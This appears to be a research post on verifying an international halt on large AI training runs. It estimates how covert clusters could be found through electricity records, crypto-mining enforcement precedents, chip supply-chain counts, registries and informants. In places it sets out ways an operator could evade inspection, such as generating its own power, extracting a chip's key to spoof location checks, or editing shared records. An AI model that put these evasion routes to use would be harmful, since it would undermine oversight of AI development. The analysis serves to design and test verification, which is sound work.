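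| Steady load | H100-equivalents | Data centres above this size, worldwide | Ordinary customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | no direct estimate | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration |
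| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Smaller businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock work |

Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres exceed 1 MW. The lower figure should be 335, the bottom of the 10 MW range, because they used the top of that range as a minimum. The 10 MW range is only a 70% confidence interval.

The estimates, from July 2023, are also out of date. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart still put the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500. But Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, counted 1,136 large data centres belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies alone at the end of that year. Most of those probably exceed 10 MW, so the total is likely near or above the top of the 2023 range. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of small data centres. Bitcoin mines add to the number of large sites. The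 US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

A search at 0.1 MW would have far more buildings to check. The United States probably has tens or hundreds of thousands of commercial customers with a similar steady load, enough for false alarms to overwhelm a search, as they do with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten may exaggerate the number when they say that a steady 100-kilowatt load blends in with millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Such a load uses 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and American commercial customers together buy about 1.4 trillion. Even if customers of exactly this size bought all of it, there would be only 1.6 million of them. Most commercial customers are much smaller, and many of the large ones close at night.

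A utility knows both how much electricity a customer uses and what business the customer claims to be in. A load that is normal for a supermarket is suspicious at a furniture warehouse. A site that looks like an ordinary building from the air may still use far too much electricity for one, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect visual and electrical evidence together to narrow the list of possible sites more than either alone.

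Inspectors who can measure the energy reaching a site can estimate how much computing it does. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests this conversion and warns that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The same electricity does about 40% more computing in Nvidia's newer racks than in H100s, so inspectors also need to know which chips are inside.

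Training also makes a site's power draw rise and fall every few seconds, because thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that ordinary industrial loads do not behave like this. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models the pattern as a regular square wave and warns that oscillations of 0.1 to 0.7 cycles per second can spread across a whole interconnected grid. In principle, a country could notice a neighbour's training run from its own side of the border.

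Both papers treat the wave as a danger to the grid and do not test whether it could reveal hidden sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* covers campuses of 300 MW and more. A 1 MW site's swings would probably be lost among those of thousands of other customers, and a half-hourly meter would average them out. The pattern is more useful to an inspector who already suspects a building and can put a fast meter on its supply line, because a cold store or a bitcoin mine would not produce the same rhythm.

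### What Malaysia's search for illegal miners found

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running racks of specialised machines that compete to validate transactions. The machines are hot, loud and always on, so covert mines are probably the closest equivalent to covert AI clusters that governments have searched for in large numbers.

Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Malaysia if operators pay their electricity bills and taxes, but many do not. Between 2020 and 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 5.14 billion ringgit (more than a billion dollars) to electricity theft, mostly linked to mining, and uncovered 14,489 premises involved, according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025).

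One way Tenaga Nasional finds stolen electricity is to put a meter on a local transformer, which supplies the surrounding streets, and compare the reading with the total from customers' own meters. If the transformer delivers 12,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, the customers' meters add up to 9,000, and the wires normally lose 600, then somebody nearby is taking the remaining 2,400 without paying, an average of 100 kilowatts. The Vibes describes a pilot scheme that uses such meters. The utility also watches for sudden jumps in demand and checks meters for tampering. By 2025 it had installed 5.56 million smart meters, which allow it to monitor customers remotely (Malay Mail, 2026).

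Police then look for heat with drones and handheld thermal devices. A Bloomberg report in The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones sweeping rows of shops and abandoned houses, and miners who put up heat shields and move often. Some neighbours complained about strange bird calls, which officers found were nature sounds that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. Another group of miners moved into a half-empty shopping mall in early 2022 and left only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral.

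Tip-offs probably led to a minority of the finds. The utility received about 1,699 complaints about crypto mining from 2020 to 2024, according to CryptoNewz's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years*. Even if every complaint had correctly identified a different address, that would explain only about 12% of the premises. Meters, heat searches and police work presumably led to the rest, though the energy minister gave no breakdown.

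The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports that smart meters alone detected 5,133 cases of theft between 2021 and 2025, with the annual count rising from 379 to 1,900. The minister credits better detection, but theft may also have increased, since stolen power is more tempting when bitcoin prices are high. The counts cannot separate the two effects. The average loss was about 8,000 ringgit per case, compared with about 355,000 for each of the 14,489 premises, and many of the smart-meter cases may not have involved mining.

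Assuming a kilowatt-hour was worth half a ringgit, the average loss equals about 710 megawatt-hours taken per mine before the utility found it. A training run at MIRI's ceiling uses about 900 megawatt-hours, or about 365 if the operator is as skilled as MIRI assumes. So an AI facility that used as much energy as the average Malaysian mine before being found might have nearly finished a forbidden run, or already finished one. A few very large mines probably raise the average, so the typical mine may have taken much less.

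The sites were also small. A mine that used 710 megawatt-hours over a year would have drawn about 80 kilowatts. Malaysian authorities had seized more than 75,000 machines since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). That is about five machines for each of the premises, or 15 kilowatts at 3 kilowatts per machine. The two totals cover different years, and police may not have found machines at every address, so the typical site drew somewhere in the tens of kilowatts. A government that controls its own grid can evidently find thousands of sites that small.

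Nobody knows what share of the mining sites has been found. In DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri of the University of Malaya said the loss figure was probably a lower bound because it leaves out undetected sites. The count of premises leaves them out too.

### How much mining survived China's ban

China had 75% of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to TechSpot's *Bitcoin mining bounces back in China*, and banned it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks where mining takes place, put China's share at zero in July and August 2021. By January 2022 it had risen to 21.11%, second to the United States, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) and its companion pages.

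Those figures are uncertain. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the rewards, and the centre's map relies on locations reported by partner pools, as CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Appears to Have Survived Ban in China* (2022) explains. Miners can appear to be elsewhere by connecting through a server abroad, and the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports data suggesting that many did so until they thought it was safe to stop. The zero was therefore probably wrong, and part of the rebound probably came from miners who had never left. Later estimates are no more precise. Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, put China's share at 14% in late October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, while Particle.news' *China Quietly Reclaims No.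 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining Despite 2021 Ban* cites an estimate of 15 to 20% from another firm, CryptoQuant.

Even the lowest of these numbers implies a large amount of electricity. Forkast reports that Chinese miners performed 30.47 billion billion calculations per second in September 2021. If their machines used between 30 and 60 joules per trillion calculations, a plausible range for the time, they drew between 0.9 and 1.8 gigawatts. That would power 20 to 40 facilities of 42 MW, each able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

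Some officials may have known about the mines and left them alone, so the return of mining may not mean that a country with a state-run grid failed to detect it. The Particle.news summary lists softer enforcement among the reasons for the return, alongside cheap surplus power and unused data centres. A treaty partner would have reason to worry whether officials missed the mines or tolerated them, since it would be relying on those officials to search their own territory.

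Iran licenses cryptocurrency miners, but in May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for four months after blackouts in major cities, and said that about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. The state power company has since offered cash rewards to people who report illegal machines. In June 2021 police seized 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran. If all of them had been running, they would have drawn roughly 10 to 20 MW, and satellites can supposedly find sites of that size.

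### Why an AI facility would be harder to find

Malaysia's transformer meters can detect cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity, because the theft makes the transformer's reading higher than the total on customers' meters. An operator that pays its bill creates no such gap to investigate. The facility's consumption appears in the billing records, but only as one more customer with a steady load.

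An AI operator also has little reason to steal power. Electricity is a bitcoin miner's main running cost, so free power can decide whether a mine makes money. The 900 megawatt-hours for a 10^24 run would cost about $90,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while the 325 H100s would cost around $10 million at 2025 prices. Stealing the power would save about one per cent of the cost of the chips, too little to justify the risk of attracting the police.

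Miners also only had to hide from their own utility and local police. A hidden AI facility's government might support it and could tell the utility to leave it alone, but the facility would have to hide from foreign intelligence services. Those services have larger budgets than a Malaysian power company but less access to its meters.

Training runs are harder to relocate than cryptocurrency mines, which helps inspectors. A miner can unplug its machines, move to another empty shop and lose only a few days of income. The operator of a training run could also move, but it would have to transport expensive hardware and interrupt the run, and it might need months in one place.

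### Grow lamps and the Kyllo ruling

Police in the United States used power bills and heat to investigate people who grew cannabis indoors. A common type of grow lamp draws 1,000 watts, so a room with twenty of them uses about as much power as the 17 unregistered H100s that would break MIRI's registration rule.

In 1991 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis at home in Florence, Oregon. They had tips from informants and obtained his electricity bills, and in January 1992 they scanned the house with a thermal camera from a car. The roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the tips, the bills and the scan, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

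In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police conduct a search, and normally need a warrant, when they learn about the inside of a home using technology that the public does not generally have. The court based this on the special protection that American law gives to homes, and distinguished a 1986 case in which it had let the government photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Kyllo therefore might not stop American inspectors from scanning a warehouse, but it would restrict them if the compute limit fell so low that a forbidden cluster fitted in a home garage.

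American courts have generally treated monthly power records as the utility's own business records, which police can get without a warrant. Smart meters complicate this because frequent readings reveal when people wake up, cook and go out. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its public utility read household meters every 15 minutes. The court allowed the readings because the city was managing its electricity supply and not looking for crime, but it warned that the answer might be different if police had easy access to the data. A treaty search that scanned every household's meter for flat loads would be close to the case the court warned about.

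### Who can read the records

Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring among national technical means, the methods a state can use without the monitored state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten say energy monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. The disagreement matters because a government checking its own grid, as Malaysia did, can see every customer, but a foreign government may see none.

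A treaty could require each side to hand over electricity records for its large customers. Scher and colleagues argue that this data is less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. They rate power monitoring as very useful for one state checking another at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, but only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory. They give it no role at 1,000 or below. Malaysia's results suggest that these ratings are too pessimistic about domestic searches, at least for operators that steal electricity.

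But a government hiding a facility can also edit the records before sharing them. Inspectors could apply Malaysia's method nationally by comparing total generation with total sales, but the gap would be far too small to notice. China's power stations supply more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so a 42 MW facility would use about 0.004% of the total, while several per cent is normally lost in the wires. Inspectors would have to install their own meters on local lines, and a government that allowed this would probably let them into the buildings too.

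Without cooperation, a state would have to spy to get electricity records. Wasil and colleagues mention stealing grid data and placing devices to measure grid activity. In 2025, the security company Dragos reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility. A stolen customer database would give a foreign intelligence service almost the same view as the utility, provided the database includes the hidden facility.

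### Inspecting smelters and other large users

Scher and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for the largest sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in free satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible. Inspectors could therefore list every site with a very large power supply and visit those whose operators say they are something else, such as aluminium smelters or desalination plants, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres.

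This seems practical because such plants are few and large. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year needs about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, or 800 MW around the clock. Inspectors could also compare a smelter's power use with its output, which would expose one that had stopped making metal, but not a small facility next to one that was still working. A 42 MW cluster would add about 5% to the smelter's load, no more than the normal difference between efficient and inefficient smelters. To find it, inspectors would have to walk around the whole site, not just the furnaces.

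### Sites that make their own power

An operator that generates its own electricity does not appear in the grid's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to evade power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make sites without a grid connection too common to attract attention. The Cambridge centre named off-grid electricity as one of the reasons mining survived in China.

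Generators also need fuel deliveries, and how often these come depends heavily on the facility's size. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, and a large road tanker carries about 30,000 litres. On those assumptions, a 10 MW facility needs two tankers a day, a 1 MW facility needs one every five days and a 0.1 MW facility needs one every seven weeks. Regular tankers at an apparently quiet warehouse would be a good clue for anyone already watching it.

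Generators also make a facility hotter. A diesel engine turns about 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity and the rest into heat, and the chips then turn the electricity into heat too. A 10 MW cluster with its own generators therefore gives off about 25 MW of heat, some of it from exhaust stacks far hotter than any chiller. At the xAI site in Memphis, gas turbines were among the easiest things for outsiders to count.

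A site that burns natural gas from a pipeline needs no fuel tankers, but its operator appears in the gas company's records instead of the electricity company's. Solar panels need neither tankers nor a pipeline, but a steady 10 MW would take roughly a square kilometre of them, plus batteries for the night. For a very large site, Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of a naval-sized reactor, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Few countries could build one, and those countries are also the best able to hide it.

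As with satellites, the evidence becomes too weak to identify the smallest sites. A 0.4 MW facility running on diesel could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days with about eight tanker deliveries, or roughly one every twelve days. A quarry or a large building site might receive as many.

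## Can the chips be traced instead of the building?

A hidden facility needs AI chips, so inspectors could track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This works well for chips not yet made, but much less well for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that already had owners by the end of 2025.

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips rather than data centres. The first is that an operator could divide a large training run among smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide it. The newest chips need liquid cooling, which might look distinctive from outside, but some H100s are air-cooled.

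Another reason to trace chips is that a rule about data centres would cover a lot of computing that has nothing to do with AI. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes on other work, according to a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate. If a treaty opened every site above 5 MW to foreign inspectors, it would include the computers behind governments' classified networks, which states would be reluctant to show anyone. The inspectors would be looking for AI chips anyway.

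Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could watch all of them. Only this one of the three arguments shows that chips can be found, and it applies only to new chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, because they look like other computer equipment from a distance. They also accept that searching for buildings might be enough if a violation took more than 50,000 chips, and they would use both methods in an international agreement.

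### What inspectors could count at each stage

An AI chip passes through several specialised plants before it reaches a data centre. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer, and a factory cuts the finished wafer into processors. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines as stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and a server maker builds the result into a computer.

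| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines, their locations, wafers each one prints |
| Processors | TSMC | Wafers started, working processors, defective ones destroyed |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and delivered |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, compared with processors and memory received |
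| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Serial numbers and first buyers |

Inspectors could compare the counts with each other. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a million of them need 80 million gigabytes. If the memory makers had delivered 88 million gigabytes and the packaging plant reported only a million H100s, the unaccounted-for eight million gigabytes would be enough for another 100,000 chips. To hide those chips, a cheat would have to falsify records at several companies, most of them in different countries.

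Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from public information. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes its estimates of how much advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity the four leading chip designers use. Comparing parts used with chips sold is harder from outside because chip models need different amounts of memory and silicon, and because factories use the parts well before anyone sells the finished chip. Inspectors with access to the factories' records would not have to estimate the parts per chip or the delay.

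Koopmanschap and Barten would add two rules to the counting. Governments would by default not let chips or chip-making equipment leave the monitored system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider this sufficient with today's supply chain, and it probably is, as long as China takes part. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, whose output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory, and might stay at around 1% until 2028 if it used only Chinese memory.

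Nvidia probably now sells more than ten million H100-equivalents a year, so even 1% of that would be over 100,000, enough for 300 clusters that could each exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within 90 days. Epoch also expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030. The shortage would slow a country that left the agreement, but inspectors would still need access to Chinese factories to know that none of their chips were diverted.

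### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of who owns the world's AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

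The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch's unit differs slightly from the one used so far because it compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, where they support it, instead of 16-bit.

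Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the known chips at the end of 2025. It says the other owners include smaller cloud companies, national computing projects, firms that buy chips for their own use, and American national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, had 850 MW of data centres running, which would be enough for about 650,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. It might therefore account for a fifth of the 3.36 million held by these other owners.

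So a million is a reasonable guess at what would remain untraced after a determined effort, but nobody has made that effort, and the figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. More chips than that could be hidden, because the figure assumes that no chip with a known owner is in a hidden facility. A company that owns 5 million H100-equivalents could hide 1% of them, perhaps at its own government's request, and that 1% would be more than 150 times as many as a run at MIRI's ceiling needs.

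The count has been revised by as much as the bound. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated both the other owners' share and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. An inspectorate with access to sales records should count more accurately than researchers working from company accounts and press reports. But for any owner that does not publish its purchases, press reports and analysts' estimates are the best evidence outsiders have.

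Epoch's ownership data end in December 2025, and the stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If 5% of that were still untraced, it would amount to two million H100-equivalents instead of one million.

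### Why an owner is not an address

Epoch's count does not cover where the chips are, or even which countries hold them, and a company based in one country often builds data centres in another. Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the customer who decides what they compute. It also mostly dates a chip from when its maker records the sale, and the buyer may be a server assembler that has not yet passed it on. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch could name the owner of 78% of the world's AI computing capacity but had identified the buildings for only 15%.

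Chips can be hard to trace even when the supplier knows the buyer and has a list of its sites. Epoch cites a Bloomberg report that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites accounted for about 86,000. Nobody has proved what happened to the other 50,000, and there may be an ordinary explanation, but that many H100s would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two months.

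Customs records can show which country chips went to. In October 2026 Epoch used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The ownership count, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts China's share at only 5.5%. Adding Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips raises it to about 9%, close to the customs-based figure. Knowing the country helps inspectors decide whose inventory to doubt, but they would still have to find the building.

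### How many chips an inventory would miss

Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI draft's lead authors, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a halt's inventory, though he says nobody knows. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement began, and others might pool gaming processors not counted as AI chips. The table converts both ends of Scher's range, and the million from Koopmanschap and Barten, into power and training runs. It uses the same assumptions as before, under which 325 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

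| Missing H100-equivalents | Power if all are running | Runs of 10^24 FLOP every 90 days | Largest single run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 30 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 1,500 | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 3,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even the optimistic end of the range, 10,000 missing chips, would be enough for about 120 forbidden runs a year under MIRI's ceiling. Those chips would not matter under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, because together they would need about eight years to reach it. The pessimistic end would be enough to break every proposed ceiling.

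These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger because the missing chips would not all have one owner. Ten thousand chips might be spread over several hundred small companies and universities that had neglected to file a form, few of which would want to break a treaty. The last column also assumes that one operator holds all the chips and can use them as efficiently as a single cluster. A single site with 500,000 chips would draw 650 MW, and satellites would almost certainly find it. The more plausible danger is a government that deliberately holds back a few thousand chips.

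### Do hidden chips wear out?

Chips fail, and if inspectors track every new one, a hidden operator cannot easily replace those it loses. Scher therefore expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

The best available figure for hardware failures comes from Meta, which reported 419 in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Rahman converts this to one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 325 chips would have about 14 failures in a 90-day run, few enough for the operator to manage with some spares.

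If every one of those failures destroyed a chip, a stock running continuously (8,760 hours a year) would lose about 16% of its remaining chips each year and halve in about four years. At that rate, a hidden stock of 10,000 would take almost 20 years to fall to 325, and a stock of 500,000 would take about 42. The real loss is probably much slower, because many hardware failures involve a cable, a power supply or some other part that a technician can replace. If only one failure in ten destroyed a chip, the stock would take about 40 years to halve.

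Meta's figure also comes from a single run on fairly new equipment, and chips may fail more often as they age. An operator can slow the losses by keeping some chips switched off until it needs them. So wear would probably matter over decades, but very little in the first few years of a halt.

Better algorithms would also outpace chip wear. Under the halt that Rahman models, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability still falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, or about five over four years. Even the fastest plausible wear only halves the number of chips in that time, so the remaining chips could train two and a half times as many models of that ability as the original stock could at the start. Wear would reduce that number only if the ban on efficiency research held software progress below about 19% a year.

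Broken chips also complicate the inventory. If the stock is now about 40 million H100-equivalents and 1% of it failed each year, owners would report 400,000 as dead annually, and inspectors would have to check that none of them were working chips bound for a hidden site. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy broken chips, certify their destruction and monitor the repair trade.

### Registries and location checks

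A chip registry lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners must update it when they sell or move a chip. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set one up in under a year. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips was there.

Sampling works well within a single site. Suppose a data centre registers 100,000 chips and its owner secretly removes 325, enough for a training run at MIRI's ceiling. An inspector checking 300 registered chips at random would have a 62% chance of finding at least one missing, and checking 920 would raise the chance to 95%. Cameras and seals could show whether chips left between visits. But sampling the registered chips cannot reveal chips that were never registered.

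Some researchers want chips to report their own location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Congestion and detours make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. With servers in several places, the method can often show which country a chip is in. It can't identify the building, which may make states more willing to accept it.

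Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can defeat the check by putting the key in another device near the server. That device can then respond in place of the real chip, which may be on the other side of the world. H100s contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret from a capable state that has the chip. They expect a more secure design to take at least two years.

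Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. If many chips stopped reporting at once, that would alert the authorities. The same hardware could also require a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a stolen chip would eventually stop working.

None of this does much to trace chips already in use. Most lack the necessary firmware (the chip's built-in control software), and it cannot be added later. Scher and colleagues note that where an update is possible, an owner could decline to install it. They suggest bundling it with security fixes, which would persuade ordinary users but not a state with a secret project.

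Another proposal is to enclose an existing chip and a small secure processor in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a device would take one to two years, and that producing enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. An engineer would need physical access to each chip to install the device, so retrofitting can stop chips from disappearing only if inspectors have already found them.

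### Sales, customs and bank records

The best evidence about chips already sold is probably their sellers' records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server manufacturers. Governments could compare these with what owners declare and question any buyer that declared fewer chips than it had bought. International inspectors would check samples of the records. Their draft's timetable allows one day to bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

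Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That seems right for the original sale, but after two or three resales the record may end with a company that no longer exists. A government that wants to hide a project also controls the domestic records that would expose it.

Customs data provide a check that no single government controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price in the largest American smuggling indictment, where about 80,000 chips were worth $2.5 billion, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. A gap that large is visible, but two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, so a gap of $10 million, about the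 price of 325 H100s, would attract no attention.

Banks and auditors have a similar limit. Rahman expects investigators in market economies to notice private purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for something like the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check their clients' identities. Such rules would help most with repeat buyers and large orders. The 325 H100s for a run at MIRI's ceiling would cost less than a ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars the world spends on AI chips each year.

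Current export controls don't prevent large-scale smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a central figure of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Epoch's central assumption is about a quarter.

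Chips would in some ways be easier to find under a halt than under export controls. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so American officials have been trying to stop a trade that the destination country allows. If China joined the halt, its police would look for the chips too, and many of their current owners might declare them if they faced no penalty. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor forecast of how many chips a halt would miss, but they show that sales rules without physical tracking can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips.

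### How complete the count must be

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips works equally well at any facility size, because inspectors follow each chip and don't need to recognise buildings. They are right about the method, but a lower compute ceiling makes each lost chip matter more. If factories produced 20 million H100-equivalents a year, losing track of one in 10,000 would leave 2,000 unaccounted for, enough for six clusters that could each break MIRI's ceiling in 90 days. To keep annual losses below one such cluster, inspectors could lose track of no more than about one chip in 60,000.

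The newest chips are easier to trace because they come in large units. A GB200 NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne and costs millions of dollars. A cheat would need two of the year's roughly 120,000, but inspectors who controlled the factories, transport and destination could plausibly track every one. A government could also make this easier by producing fewer racks.

Old chips have no such chain of custody, so inspectors would have to reconstruct one from records that the chips' owners kept for other purposes. Epoch counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An inventory of them would need to be about 99.8% complete to leave too few missing for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and 99.998% complete for a run of 10^24 FLOP. An inventory that was 99.9% complete, far better than anyone has yet managed, would still miss about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the 325 needed for the smaller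 run would be less than 2% of those.

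## Would the people involved give a hidden facility away?

A cluster of 325 chips gives off little heat and leaves few records, but people still have to buy it, install it, run it and guard it. Any of them could tell a foreign government where it is, as informants have done with secret nuclear sites. The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know about the facility and how likely each of them is to talk. We can estimate the number of people much better than the likelihood that each will talk.

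### Who a covert run needs

The operator needs researchers to design the training run, engineers to keep it going, technicians to replace failed parts, and guards. Before that, builders and electricians have to prepare the site, and suppliers have to provide the chips and cooling equipment. If a government is behind the project, some officials will know about it too. Nobody seems to have published staffing figures for a covert AI facility, so the staffing numbers below are rough guesses. The three facility sizes could complete training runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

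| People | 0.4 MW | 4 MW | 42 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 15 | 40 | 150 |
| Technicians | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Guards | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Builders and installers | 15 | 100 | 600 |
| Suppliers and officials | 10 | 30 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |

Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the overall pattern is probably right. The largest site uses a hundred times as much power as the smallest but needs only about twenty times as many people, because some jobs take the same number of people at a site of any size. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, whether the site has 40 servers or 4,000. Splitting a run among several small sites would require more people, since each site would need its own technicians and guards.

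Many of these people would not know what they were working on. An electrician might think the building was an ordinary data centre. But a low limit makes a violation easier to recognise. Under MIRI's draft, a technician would only have to count more than 16 H100s and learn that they were unregistered.

### Watching the researchers

Researchers are the scarcest people on the list and so the obvious ones to watch. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and says the group critical to frontier development is commonly thought to number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Perhaps a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and somewhere between a few million and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Aaron Scher's gut estimate is that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present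 rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them, and two large states could certainly keep track of that many people.

However, a hidden run might not need any of the 500, because Scher's estimate is about inventing better methods and an operator can break a compute limit using public ones. If each of the 50 to 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 had a team of 30, then 1,500 to 3,000 people had already done what MIRI's draft would forbid, or fewer if some worked on several models. Far fewer have worked on a run of 10^26 FLOP. So as the limit falls, inspectors have to watch more people to find smaller projects.

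A researcher who joins a secret project may stop publishing, leave an employer without naming a new one, or move to a city with no obvious AI work. Similar signs have revealed secret work before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But Flyorov saw an entire field go quiet at once. If a tenth of the 70,000 conference attendees changed jobs or stopped publishing each year, an intelligence agency would have 7,000 cases to explain. If a covert project had hired 15 of those people, only about one case in 470 would lead to it. The first year of a halt would be the worst time to look, because the halt would push thousands of researchers into new jobs.

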